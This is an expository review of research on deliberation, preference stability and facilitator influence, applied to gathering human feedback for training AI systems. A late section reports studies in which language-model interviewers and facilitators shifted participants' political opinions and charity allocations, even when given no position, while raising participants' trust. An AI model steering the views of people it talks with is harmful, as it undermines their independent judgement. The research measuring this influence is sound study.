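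Jury awards should be more predictable than individual awards, because differences between people partly cancel out. If six people judge independently, their average award should vary from one jury to the next by only about 40% as much as one person's award does, since the standard deviation falls by a factor of √6. But Sunstein and colleagues found that discussion made awards more erratic. If a second jury hearing the same case is treated as a kind of retest, these verdicts were unstable.

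The severity shift in jury awards may not apply to willingness to pay. Jurors decide how much a defendant should pay, while people valuing a wetland are asked how much they would pay themselves, and in Scotland discussion lowered the amounts people offered for goose conservation. Juries also have to agree on one figure, so the result is better evidence about joint valuations than about amounts people write down in private.

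### Like-minded groups with and without rules

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, provide the clearest demonstration of group polarization in politics. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another, while the views of the two cities moved further apart. But the sample was small, and there were no mixed groups for comparison.

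The Finnish mini-public on immigration mentioned earlier tested the effect of group composition. Researchers used 14 survey questions to score people's attitudes from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most permissive), and left out people with middling views. They randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups, to mixed groups with four opponents and four supporters, or to a control group that only answered surveys. Every discussion group had a factual briefing, a moderator and written rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions.

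Opponents of immigration became more permissive even in like-minded groups, where group polarization would have made them more hostile. Their average rose from 5.05 to 5.72 by the end of the day and to 6.15 three weeks later. Among opponents in mixed groups, it rose from 4.33 to 6.12 by the end of the day. Supporters became slightly more permissive in like-minded groups, which is the only sign of polarization, and hardly changed in mixed groups.

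In the control group, which had no discussion, the average for opponents rose by 0.49 and the average for supporters fell by 0.51, probably because the researchers had selected people with clear views, some of whom had given a more extreme answer than usual the first time. Subtracting these changes leaves a shift of only about 0.2 points by the end of the day for opponents in like-minded groups, compared with 1.3 for those in mixed groups. Supporters in both kinds of group ended at least half a point more permissive than the control group's changes would imply. Discussion therefore seems to have moved most people in the same direction, wherever they started. They may have found the arguments for immigration more convincing, or they may have felt that tolerant answers were more acceptable.

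All the Finnish discussion groups had rules, so this experiment cannot show whether rules prevent polarization. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* describes an experiment that tested this by introducing deliberative norms into like-minded discussions. In *Samtal om svenskan*, a study of discussions about the Swedish language, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) report that rules combined with moderation counteract polarization in like-minded groups. It is less clear whether the rules or the moderation produce this effect.

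The subject and the task could matter as well as the rules and moderators. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a laboratory experiment from 2026, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. The researchers varied whether groups were like-minded or mixed, and whether they decided unanimously or by taking the median proposal. Discussion consistently moved the allocations towards standards of fairness instead of making them more extreme. A widely shared idea of a fair split may have given even like-minded people a reason to moderate their proposals.

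### Polarization, conformity and domination in deliberative polls

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups. Counting each issue in each group as a separate case gave 2,601 cases. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured three changes. Homogenization means that opinions within a group became less spread out. Polarization means that the group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination means that the average moved towards the view that socially advantaged members held at the start, whether or not those members did most of the talking.

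| Change | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men, or by members with more education, more income or all three advantages | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

A negative effect size means the opposite happened on average. All the effects are small. A group of 20 would homogenize slightly more than average if two members each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Advantaged and disadvantaged members also moved towards each other, and the advantaged generally moved slightly further.

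Luskin and colleagues conclude that people mostly changed their minds by weighing the arguments, because social pressure should have produced all three effects far more often than not. But if participants' opinions had stayed fixed and their answers had only varied at random, about half the groups would still have appeared to polarize and half to moderate. The researchers can partly answer this objection, because the average opinion on an issue shifted by 0.092 in one direction or the other, more than random error would easily produce. The average individual answer moved by 0.203, or about four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale, but this figure includes error as well as real change.

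Random error may also account for some of the apparent moderation. If a group's true average is at the midpoint, chance will put its first measured average slightly to one side, and the next measurement will probably move back toward the middle. That shift would count as moderation even if nobody had changed their mind. This bias affects only groups near the midpoint and is too small to hide polarization on the scale Sunstein described.

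Sunstein (2000) accepted that groups in Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive material on each issue. Luskin and colleagues also point to the random make-up of the groups, the freedom to disagree at the end, and the organisers' efforts to discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion. By contrast, Colorado's groups were like-minded by design, and juries have to reach a verdict. Many of the conflicting results therefore come from different kinds of discussion. This may explain why a 2023 review of 80 papers, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found a roughly even split between those reporting that deliberation increased polarization and those reporting that it reduced it.

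### Separating persuasion from random error

To find out whether people influenced one another, researchers have to separate real changes of opinion from inconsistent answers. A model developed for a set of American town hall meetings is one way to do this. On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss how to reduce the federal budget deficit, and assigned them at random to tables of about ten. Participants rated six proposals, such as cutting defence spending or raising taxes on the rich, on a five-point scale when they arrived and again at the end of the day.

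The model treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = general left–right leaning + view of this particular proposal + random error

The change in a person's answer over the day includes errors from both surveys, so counting changed answers would greatly overstate how much people persuaded one another.

The model estimates each person's general leaning from their answers to several proposals. Someone who answers one question by mistake is unlikely to make mistakes in the same direction on the others. If her answers on taxes, defence and public services all move to the right, her leaning has probably changed.

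It then uses the random seating, which gave some tables more conservatives than others by chance. If people at those tables moved further to the right than similar people elsewhere, their companions must have caused the difference. The researchers measured each table's make-up from the answers its members gave on arrival, before they could influence one another.

The last step is to look for changes in people's views on a single proposal that their leanings do not explain. One person's random error should be unrelated to a neighbour's, so if most people at one table become more favourable to a sales tax while people at other tables do not, the model attributes the shared change to that table's discussion.

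Both kinds of persuasion were substantial. People moved to the right at more conservative tables and to the left at more liberal ones. People at the same table also tended to change their views of particular proposals together, and this tendency was equally strong among liberals, moderates and conservatives. The researchers found the same pattern in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

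The researchers found no sign that conservatives were especially influenced by other conservatives, or liberals by other liberals, and took this as evidence against group polarization. But their test is narrower than Sunstein's claim. If everyone at a table is equally drawn towards the others, their views may simply meet in the middle, or they may converge while the table's average becomes more extreme. The researchers also argued that people were not just conforming, because they filled in the last survey privately. Privacy reduces the pressure to agree, but people can still adopt their neighbours' opinion without thinking much about the reasons for it.

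In the model, only changes that people at a table shared count as effects of discussion. One person's independent change of mind is indistinguishable from error, and a shift that the briefing caused equally at every table does not count as persuasion between participants.

Studies of stability also need to separate real change from error, because the difference between two answers given after a discussion includes the error in each answer. Surveying people a third time helps. If a man ticks the wrong box at the end of an event, his opinion will seem to jump and then return at the follow-up. A real change that fades looks the same on that question, but it should also appear in his answers to related questions, while a slip should not. A researcher who asks several related questions in each survey can therefore estimate how much of the apparent instability is error.

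### Opinion mixing

The average and spread of a group's opinions can stay the same while people swap places in the order from least to most in favour. Goyal and colleagues call this opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's tau, the correlation that researchers used in the heart pump trial. Here, tau compares the order of people's opinions before and after an event. If everyone moves two points in favour of a proposal, the order stays the same and tau is 1. If the second order is unrelated to the first, tau is about 0.

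Two online deliberative polls run with Meta, Facebook's owner, each had a randomly assigned control group that answered the same surveys without a briefing or discussion.

| Poll | People who deliberated | Control group | Median tau after deliberation | Median tau in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, on safety in virtual worlds | 6,342 in 32 countries | 6,101 | 0.248 | 0.296 |
| 2023, on generative AI | 1,529 in four countries | 1,094 | 0.327 | 0.385 |

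On 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, tau was lower among people who deliberated. Goyal and colleagues suggest that participants were reconsidering their positions rather than moving towards the average.

The control groups may be more informative about stability. Their tau of 0.296 means that a person who was more favourable than another in the first survey had only about a 65% probability of still being so in the second, compared with 50% by chance. With deliberation the probability was about 62%, so most of the reshuffling happened without any discussion.

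Discussion had a more distinctive effect on the spread of opinions. In 2022, the spread widened on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two in the control group. Conformity is therefore unlikely to explain the changes as a whole. But a lower tau could mean either that people had reconsidered or that their answers had become more erratic.

### Stable answers that depend on the group

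Even if people keep the positions they reach in a discussion for years, they might have reached different ones in a different group. Suppose one of the four people who discussed the tax had been replaced by someone who knew three arguments against it, including the one the others already knew. The group would still have pooled four arguments in favour, but now three against, and everyone would have ended at 6 instead of 8.

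An ordinary retest cannot detect this, because it treats the lasting influence of the group as part of each person's preference. A person's answer after discussion can be divided as follows:

answer = the person's average across all the groups he or she might have joined + effect of the actual group + random error

In a hypothetical example, lasting differences between people contribute a variance of 4 to their answers, the effects of their discussion groups contribute 2, and random error contributes 1. When researchers retest people who keep the effect of their group, the intraclass correlation is (4 + 2)/(4 + 2 + 1), or about 0.86, which looks excellent. If the same people could go through the process twice with different companions, and without remembering the first discussion, the correlation between their answers would be 4/7, or about 0.57.

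Researchers can't run that experiment on one person, but they can compare randomly assigned groups, as Tufano did with the vinegar markets. Those groups ended up far apart, while the groups in the American discussions of medical evidence hardly differed, so the risk varies greatly with the task.

Researchers surveyed people at the budget meetings only on arrival and at the end of the day. A later survey could have shown whether people from the same table still held similar opinions after they went home. If they did, the discussions had produced lasting opinions that people might not have formed at a different table.

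## The influence of facilitators, expert witnesses and briefing materials

Participants in a discussion influence one another, but the organisers choose the facilitator, the expert witnesses and the briefing materials. If a different facilitator or briefing would have led the same participants to a different view, their answers depend partly on the organisers' choices, even if they hold those answers firmly afterwards.

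### Facilitators who take sides

In São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa, citizens met in groups to discuss national economic priorities, including the use of oil revenue. The organisers picked discussion leaders at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly gave some of them more than one group. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used this arrangement to estimate how far the leader shaped the result. Differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, according to Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*

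A share like this is hard to judge without knowing how large it would be by chance. If 20 leaders each ran two groups and had no influence at all, knowing who led each group would still account for about half the variation, because each leader would have so few groups. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of influence, since opinions moved towards the leader's own. But the researchers recorded the leaders' views a week after the meetings, so some leaders may have picked up their group's opinion. Humphreys and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the leaders would have had to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

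Spada and Vreeland avoided this problem by assigning opinions to moderators at random. In 2007, they let 107 students on a politics course at Yale decide the course requirements by a majority vote that was binding on the whole class. The students did not know they were in an experiment. They spent 15 minutes in groups of four to six discussing whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one, then voted in secret.

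A graduate student moderated each group. Some moderators stayed neutral, while the others read out three short statements in favour of one option, at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. The last column of the table was calculated from the published percentages.

| Moderator's position | Students | Preferred the long paper beforehand | Voted for the long paper |
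|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| In favour of three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| In favour of the long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 |

Compared with the neutral groups, support for the long paper was about 20 percentage points higher where the moderator argued for it and 14 points lower where the moderator argued against it. When the students then discussed exams, moderators who argued for a single final exam, which few students wanted, reduced support for the popular alternative by about 20 points. Yet the moderators had complained that the script left them unable to influence anyone.

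The experiment provides weaker evidence than 107 independent votes would. Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent because they had assigned them to groups at random. But everyone in a group heard the same moderator and discussion, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of 24 groups. The moderators also gave reasons for their opinions. One reminded students that they could use the short paper as a draft of the long one, an argument that might have been just as persuasive in a leaflet or from another student.

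Even a rule that favours neither option may affect the result. In randomly chosen groups, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. This rule raised the vote for the long paper by 17 points whatever the moderator's position, perhaps because it helped the minority be heard. It had no significant effect in the discussion of exams, where the minority was smaller.

### Facilitators who keep their opinions to themselves

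Most organisers of deliberative polls and citizens' juries tell facilitators to stay neutral. An experiment by John Fulwider, which Spada and Vreeland cite, found that people were more likely to change their opinions in groups with a moderator than in groups without one. But Farrar and colleagues found no robust differences in policy views between groups with active and passive moderators, as long as the moderators did not express views of their own.

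Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, looked for the kind of influence that leaders had in São Tomé. In April 2015, they brought 370 people from across Tanzania to Dar es Salaam for a two-day deliberative poll on how the country should manage its newly discovered natural gas. They randomly assigned participants and facilitators to 25 groups of about 15, and told facilitators to encourage everyone to speak and not to give any opinion. The groups did not have to agree or vote, and participants later answered the survey individually.

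Facilitators' initial views were almost unrelated to participants' final views. When a facilitator was initially one standard deviation more favourable to a policy, participants were on average 0.02 standard deviations more favourable afterwards (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.07). Each facilitator led only one session on each topic, so the researchers could not separate a facilitator's effect from that of the group. However, the differences between groups, which would include both effects, were not significant either.

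Facilitators and independent note-takers also reported what each group had concluded. Sandefur and colleagues write that these reports were unrelated to the facilitators' own views, but their published estimates include one significant relationship, in which the reports tended to go against those views. This relationship does not affect the main results, which come from participants' own answers, but it is a reason to ask participants directly instead of relying on someone's summary of the discussion.

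The contrast with São Tomé suggests that training and private answers protect participants from their facilitator. But the two events took place in different countries with different people, so the comparison cannot show which precaution worked. Even with a neutral facilitator, others in the discussion can steer it. In *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau et al. (2025) randomly placed union leaders in minimum-wage discussions among workers in Myanmar, and the leaders built agreement around the union's preferred policy.

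### Whether people change their minds before the discussion starts

If people mostly change their minds while listening to experts or reading, the choice of witnesses and materials matters more than the choice of facilitator. The citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Queensland rainforest, gives this idea some support. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes how 12 randomly selected citizens spent four days visiting the road, questioning technical experts and community representatives, and writing a report. The jurors' preferences moved considerably closer together.

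*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer argue that much of what people call deliberation happens inside each person's head. This is reflection in Karimi's sense, although the jurors reflected in each other's company and could question the witnesses.

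The order of events may explain part of the result. The information phase came first, so jurors could correct misunderstandings before the discussion, and an argument that persuaded someone on the second day could not persuade them again on the fourth. Jurors who expected to have to defend a recommendation may also have listened more carefully than people who only had to listen. In that case, the prospect of discussion contributed to changes that happened before it began.

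In the Tanzanian experiment, a separate group of about 300 people watched a half-hour video on the arguments for and against various gas policies but did not attend the event. The people invited to the event in Dar es Salaam saw the same video first. Some weeks after the event, the researchers telephoned both groups and a control group that had not seen the video. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations.

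| Outcome | Video alone | Video and invitation to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying the revenue out as cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

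The short video taught people something but did not significantly change their views on any policy. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not information, changed opinions at the two-day event. The design cannot establish this, because the event also included question-and-answer sessions with experts. Participants in the event learned more than the video group, which suggests that they also received more information. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of what participants heard from experts from the effect of what they heard from one another.

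The American trial on medical evidence provides a little information about the influence of experts, because its four kinds of deliberation gave participants different amounts of contact with them. Everyone received the same reading materials. Scores on the knowledge test rose by 8 percentage points among those who only read, 12.5 among those who also had a two-hour discussion with no experts, and 17 among members of the 20-hour panels, who questioned seven experts. The gain was only about 11 points in the online groups, which heard recorded answers from three experts. Discussion can therefore help people learn from a briefing even if no expert is present.

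Opinions on the hardest question changed significantly only in the 20-hour panels, whose members became more likely to think that evidence should take priority over the preferences of patients and doctors. But these panels had more time and case studies as well as more experts, so Carman and colleagues could not tell which of these caused the change.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Jurors in Queensland saw the road for themselves and could question witnesses, while Tanzanians who only watched the video could do neither. Information may change opinions mainly when people can question it and have a reason to use it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to question experts, discuss the issue as a group, do both, or do neither.

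### Who chooses the witnesses

Information from witnesses can improve people's answers and still push them in one direction. In Tanzania, participants turned against paying gas revenue directly to citizens, which brought them closer to the views of the officials, academics and other members of the elite whom the researchers surveyed separately. Participants might have deferred to experts who shared the elite's opinion, and a panel with more advocates of cash payments might have had a different effect. But participants also became keener to export the gas, which the elite favoured less than ordinary citizens did, so they were not just adopting elite opinion. However, the experts they met may have held different views from the elite sample.

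The Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon, has a standard way of balancing witnesses. Knobloch and Gastil (2021), in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, explain that 20 to 24 citizens spend four or five days studying a proposal that the public will soon vote on. They hear from campaigners on both sides and from experts on the proposal's likely effects, then write a statement for voters with the main facts and the best arguments for and against.

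Organisers can balance the witnesses more easily when a ballot offers only yes or no. On a question such as how to use a country's gas revenue, someone must first decide which options deserve a witness. Even when two campaigners have equal time, one can be more skilled, and the one who speaks last may leave a stronger impression. Organisers could measure these effects by showing half the groups the witnesses in reverse order, or by giving half of them an equally accurate briefing that starts from different facts. Spada and Vreeland recommended using their experimental method to study information packages and message framing in this way.

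Knobloch and Gastil analysed surveys from 15 of these reviews and found that participants who thought the process was rigorous and respectful were much more likely to be satisfied and to feel they had learned enough to decide. But people can't easily tell whether a briefing has left out an important argument they have never heard, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the briefing was balanced. The reviews also covered different proposals, from taxes to the legalisation of marijuana, so comparing their conclusions would not show how much the choice of witnesses mattered.

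### How well the safeguards work

Organisers often ask people with opposing interests to approve the briefing. In Tanzania, researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the script of the video and approved it. Such a panel should catch claims that favour one party, but it is less likely to notice an assumption that all its members share, such as the idea that the government rather than its citizens should decide how to spend the money. Since everyone who received information saw the same video, the experiment could not show whether the panel had made the video fairer.

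Scripts have better evidence behind them, but only as a way to make facilitators interchangeable. At Yale, Spada and Vreeland found no differences between the 12 moderators beyond those the scripts explained. In the American trial, Carman and colleagues gave facilitators detailed, pre-tested guides and had them report any departures after each session. The groups ended up with very similar answers. However, the Yale scripts also moved votes by 20 points. If every facilitator reads from a biased script, the bias will be the same everywhere and harder to detect.

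Training could have a similar effect. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators, who often have a background in resolving conflicts, may unintentionally steer groups towards agreement. They offer this as one possible reason why groups in deliberative polls do not polarize. If they are right, even groups with different moderators would be steered the same way, because the moderators learned the same habits.

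Facilitators with a stake in the outcome are a more obvious danger. Spada attended budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where some moderators shouted at participants and warned that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects. Spada and Vreeland recommend finding out moderators' opinions in advance and, where the stakes are high, pairing moderators who disagree. They also suggest warning participants that a moderator may try to influence them. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from experiments on persuasion, in which opposing messages can cancel each other out and warnings can make people harder to persuade.

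Assigning facilitators at random makes it harder for an interest group to place its own people where they would have the most influence. It doesn't protect a discussion group that happens to get a domineering facilitator, but facilitators' biases should partly cancel out across many groups. Random assignment also lets researchers measure those biases, as they did in São Tomé.

### Parallel panels

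The most direct way to test whether a result depends on the organisers is to hold several panels on the same question. Suppose a city randomly divides 200 volunteers between two panels on a proposed charge for driving into the centre. Each panel has its own facilitators, witnesses and briefing. At the end, 70% of one panel and 40% of the other support the charge. A month later, nearly everyone gives the same answer again. These opinions would count as highly reliable in a retest of individuals, but the city still does not know whether an informed public would support the charge.

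The retest measures the organisers' lasting influence as part of each person's opinion, as it does the influence of a discussion group. Comparing panels reveals the organisers' influence because it differs between the answers being compared.

How far apart two panels should be depends on their size as well as on the organisers. For people drawn at random, the variance of a panel's average opinion is

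(variance between people ÷ number of people) + variance between events

Suppose people rate the charge from 0 to 10 and their ratings have a variance of 4. If the organisers' choices make no difference, the gap between the averages of two 25-person panels will have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If those choices shift whole panels up or down with a variance of 1, the standard deviation will be about 1.5 points. Recruiting 100 people for each panel would reduce it only to 1.4, because everyone on a panel hears the same witnesses.

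Small panels can also disagree by chance. If the public is evenly divided, two juries of 12 will differ by at least three votes about 30% of the time, even if the organisers have no influence. For the same reason, agreement between two small juries is only weak evidence that a third would agree. Comparing how far each person's opinion moved from its starting point would remove some of this noise.

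Parallel panels must also differ in whatever influence is being tested, such as the briefing materials. The 76 groups in the American trial were close to parallel panels, but they all used the same reading materials, so their agreement does not show how a different briefing would have affected them. The same is true of the groups in Tanzania, which all watched the same video.

In a stricter test, several teams of organisers would take the same question, and each would choose its own witnesses and write its own briefing. If their panels disagreed, researchers could run a further experiment to find out why. For example, they could randomly assign 16 panels to the eight combinations of two briefings, two sets of witnesses and two styles of facilitation, with two panels per combination. They could then compare the two briefings, the two sets of witnesses or the two styles using all 16 panels,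 eight on each side.

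## Collecting considered human feedback for AI systems

Developers of chatbots also collect people's preferences in order to act on them, and they also usually ask only once. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers so that

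probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers' scores differ by 1, the model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that developers may come to rely more on tasks with checkable answers, but argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

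The instructions affect whose preferences developers collect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early model, as writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They assessed prospective annotators partly by how well the annotators' rankings agreed with their own. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries who were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. A retest would measure people's own preferences only in the second case, because in the first it would measure how consistently annotators apply the researchers' standard.

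### How annotators compare answers

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text on the screen so that annotators had to move a mouse over the words to read them. They paid 300 people $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons. On average, annotators paused on 55% of the words in the two answers. This understates how much they read, because people take in short words at a glance, but they skipped more towards the end of an answer, especially one they went on to reject.

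Three annotators compared each pair of answers, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25. That corresponds to two annotators choosing the same answer about 62% of the time, assuming both answers were equally likely to win. Annotators who disagreed had read slightly more slowly and gone back and forth between the answers more often, perhaps because they found the choice hard. The slower participants in the kidney study may have found their choices hard too.

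### How often annotators repeat their choices

Few datasets contain the repeated questions needed to check whether preferences are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but that difference could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. Some of the changed judgments may have been to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than to the other answer.

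Suppose each person has a fixed preference and gives the wrong answer with probability e. Two answers then match with probability (1 − e)² + e², so a match rate of 68% implies an error rate of 20%. This is at the top of the range that Keswani and colleagues found for choices between kidney patients.

Errors like these also limit how accurate a reward model can appear. For the strong preferences, the implied error rate is about 15%, so even a model that always predicted people's true preferences would match only about 85% of their answers. The reward model in this study matched 72.8%. In the kidney study, models trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

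Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases in which one person had happened to rate two very similar exchanges. They found 683 such cases, and in 20% of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But in more than half of the inconsistent cases, the chatbot's two answers were not identical, so the annotator may have had a reason to score them differently.

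In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the corresponding figure was 36%. This is also too high an estimate of error, because only three of the seven pairs of prompts meant the same thing. For those three, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors do not cancel out. But consistent annotators are not necessarily more careful, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent however little thought they give it.

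### Attempts to collect more considered feedback

One approach is to have annotators who disagree talk to each other. In *Cicero* (2018), pairs of online workers argued about a question in a live chat. Some workers had to wait for a partner, which raised the cost. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), two or three annotators discussed why their ratings differed and wrote a guideline for later annotators. The researchers added five such guidelines to the instructions for rating toxic comments and six to those for judging how similar words are. This spreads the cost of each discussion over the later judgements that use its guideline.

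Another approach uses a language model to help people reflect before they judge. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what it means for a simulated apple picker to behave respectfully, and nine people how a driverless car should choose whom to harm. Participants criticised examples of behaviour. The language model then guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others, and participants explained why these did or did not matter. Afterwards, each participant judged 50 new cases. A model given the whole dialogue predicted these judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than one given criticised examples without the reflective exchange.

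This improvement may have come from giving the model more information rather than from making people's preferences more stable. Participants judged the cases only once, after the language model had suggested what to consider, so the dialogue could also have influenced the judgements it helped to predict.

Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues used a similar dialogue to build a "moral graph" in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). About 500 Americans talked to GPT-4 about how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. They then judged which of the values people had expressed were wiser in a given situation. Nearly 90% felt that the process represented them well. In a sample dialogue, though, GPT-4 asked a participant whether reading the Bible made them feel more aligned with their values, and they agreed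 in almost the same words. The value recorded in such cases may come from GPT-4's wording rather than from the participant.

Other projects asked groups for rules or joint statements. For Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles with broad support. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts a statement from the written opinions of a small group and revises it after members criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their opinions tended to move closer together.

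More recent studies have put language models into live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real money between charities. They divided the money privately before and after each discussion, which lasted up to five minutes. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one.

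Studies have so far either retested people or helped them deliberate, but not both. Keswani and colleagues and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated the same questions days later, without any discussion or guided reflection in between. Blair and colleagues collected one set of judgements, and Parisi and colleagues measured change across a discussion. We therefore have no good estimate of how much more repeatable deliberation makes feedback for AI.

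### AI interviewers and facilitators that change people's views

An AI system that helps people reflect may also influence what they conclude. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some then spoke to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Even when the researchers gave the model no position to defend, participants moved towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. A control group instead recorded their views aloud, and their answers before and after correlated at 0.94. Memory probably raised that correlation, since they answered twice in one session, but the comparison suggests that the conversation caused more of the change than putting an opinion into words did.

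When talking to a language model changes people's opinions, the direction of the change is not always a bad sign. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six language models, either about policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered or, in the control group, about travel. Ten minutes of policy discussion tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Agreement with a deliberative poll is also an uncertain standard, since participants in one such poll, America in One Room, had mostly returned to their earlier opinions after ten months.

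Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how the six models influenced opinions. Switching to another company's model may therefore not reveal a bias, because the models may share it.

In Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, AI facilitators changed the share of money some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. These shifts come from an exploratory analysis of several charities, so the largest may be partly due to chance. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator influenced the result. They also said AI facilitators made discussions more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, but such ratings are weak evidence that an interviewer is neutral.

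### One careful judgement or twelve quick ones

An hour of annotators' time could buy one deliberated judgement or twelve five-minute judgements from different people. If the quick judgements contain independent random errors, averaging all twelve reduces the error variance to one-twelfth. Suppose a developer wants to know how people would rate an answer on average if they considered it fully. The expected squared error of the estimate is

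(shared error)² + (variance between people + random error variance) ÷ number of people

Shared error is the amount by which quick ratings are wrong in the same direction, for example because annotators skip the end of the answer. Averaging the ratings does not reduce it.

In a hypothetical survey, people rate answers from 0 to 10, their considered ratings have a variance of 4, and haste adds random error with a variance of 2. The average of twelve quick ratings has an expected squared error of 0.5 plus the square of the error they share. One deliberated rating would have an expected squared error of 4 even if deliberation removed every mistake, because people's considered ratings differ. Spending the hour on one deliberated rating therefore gives a lower expected error only if the shared error is more than about 1.9 points.

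With a larger budget of 100 hours, raters could give 100 deliberated ratings or 1,200 quick ones, and a shared error of only about 0.2 points would be enough to favour deliberation. In practice the error would have to be larger, because deliberation doesn't remove every error and members of a discussion group influence one another.

Majority voting filters out occasional individual errors but amplifies errors that most voters make. If twelve people share a preference and each independently answers wrongly 20% of the time, a majority vote, with ties settled at random, is wrong only about 1% of the time. But if a false claim near the end of an answer misleads 60% of quick readers, a majority vote of twelve such readers will be wrong about 75% of the time, and adding more of them will raise that rate.

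In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) partly test whether reflection makes preferences more stable. They aimed to have five people answer each question, then gave people a chance to revise an answer without new information. The table compares individual answers with majority votes.

| Task | One person, first answer | One person, second look | Vote on first answers | Vote on second looks |
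|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a film reviewer's rating (squared error, lower is better) | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| Mathematics questions (correct) | 83.0% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| Questions about the order and timing of events (correct) | 38.2% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 58.0% |

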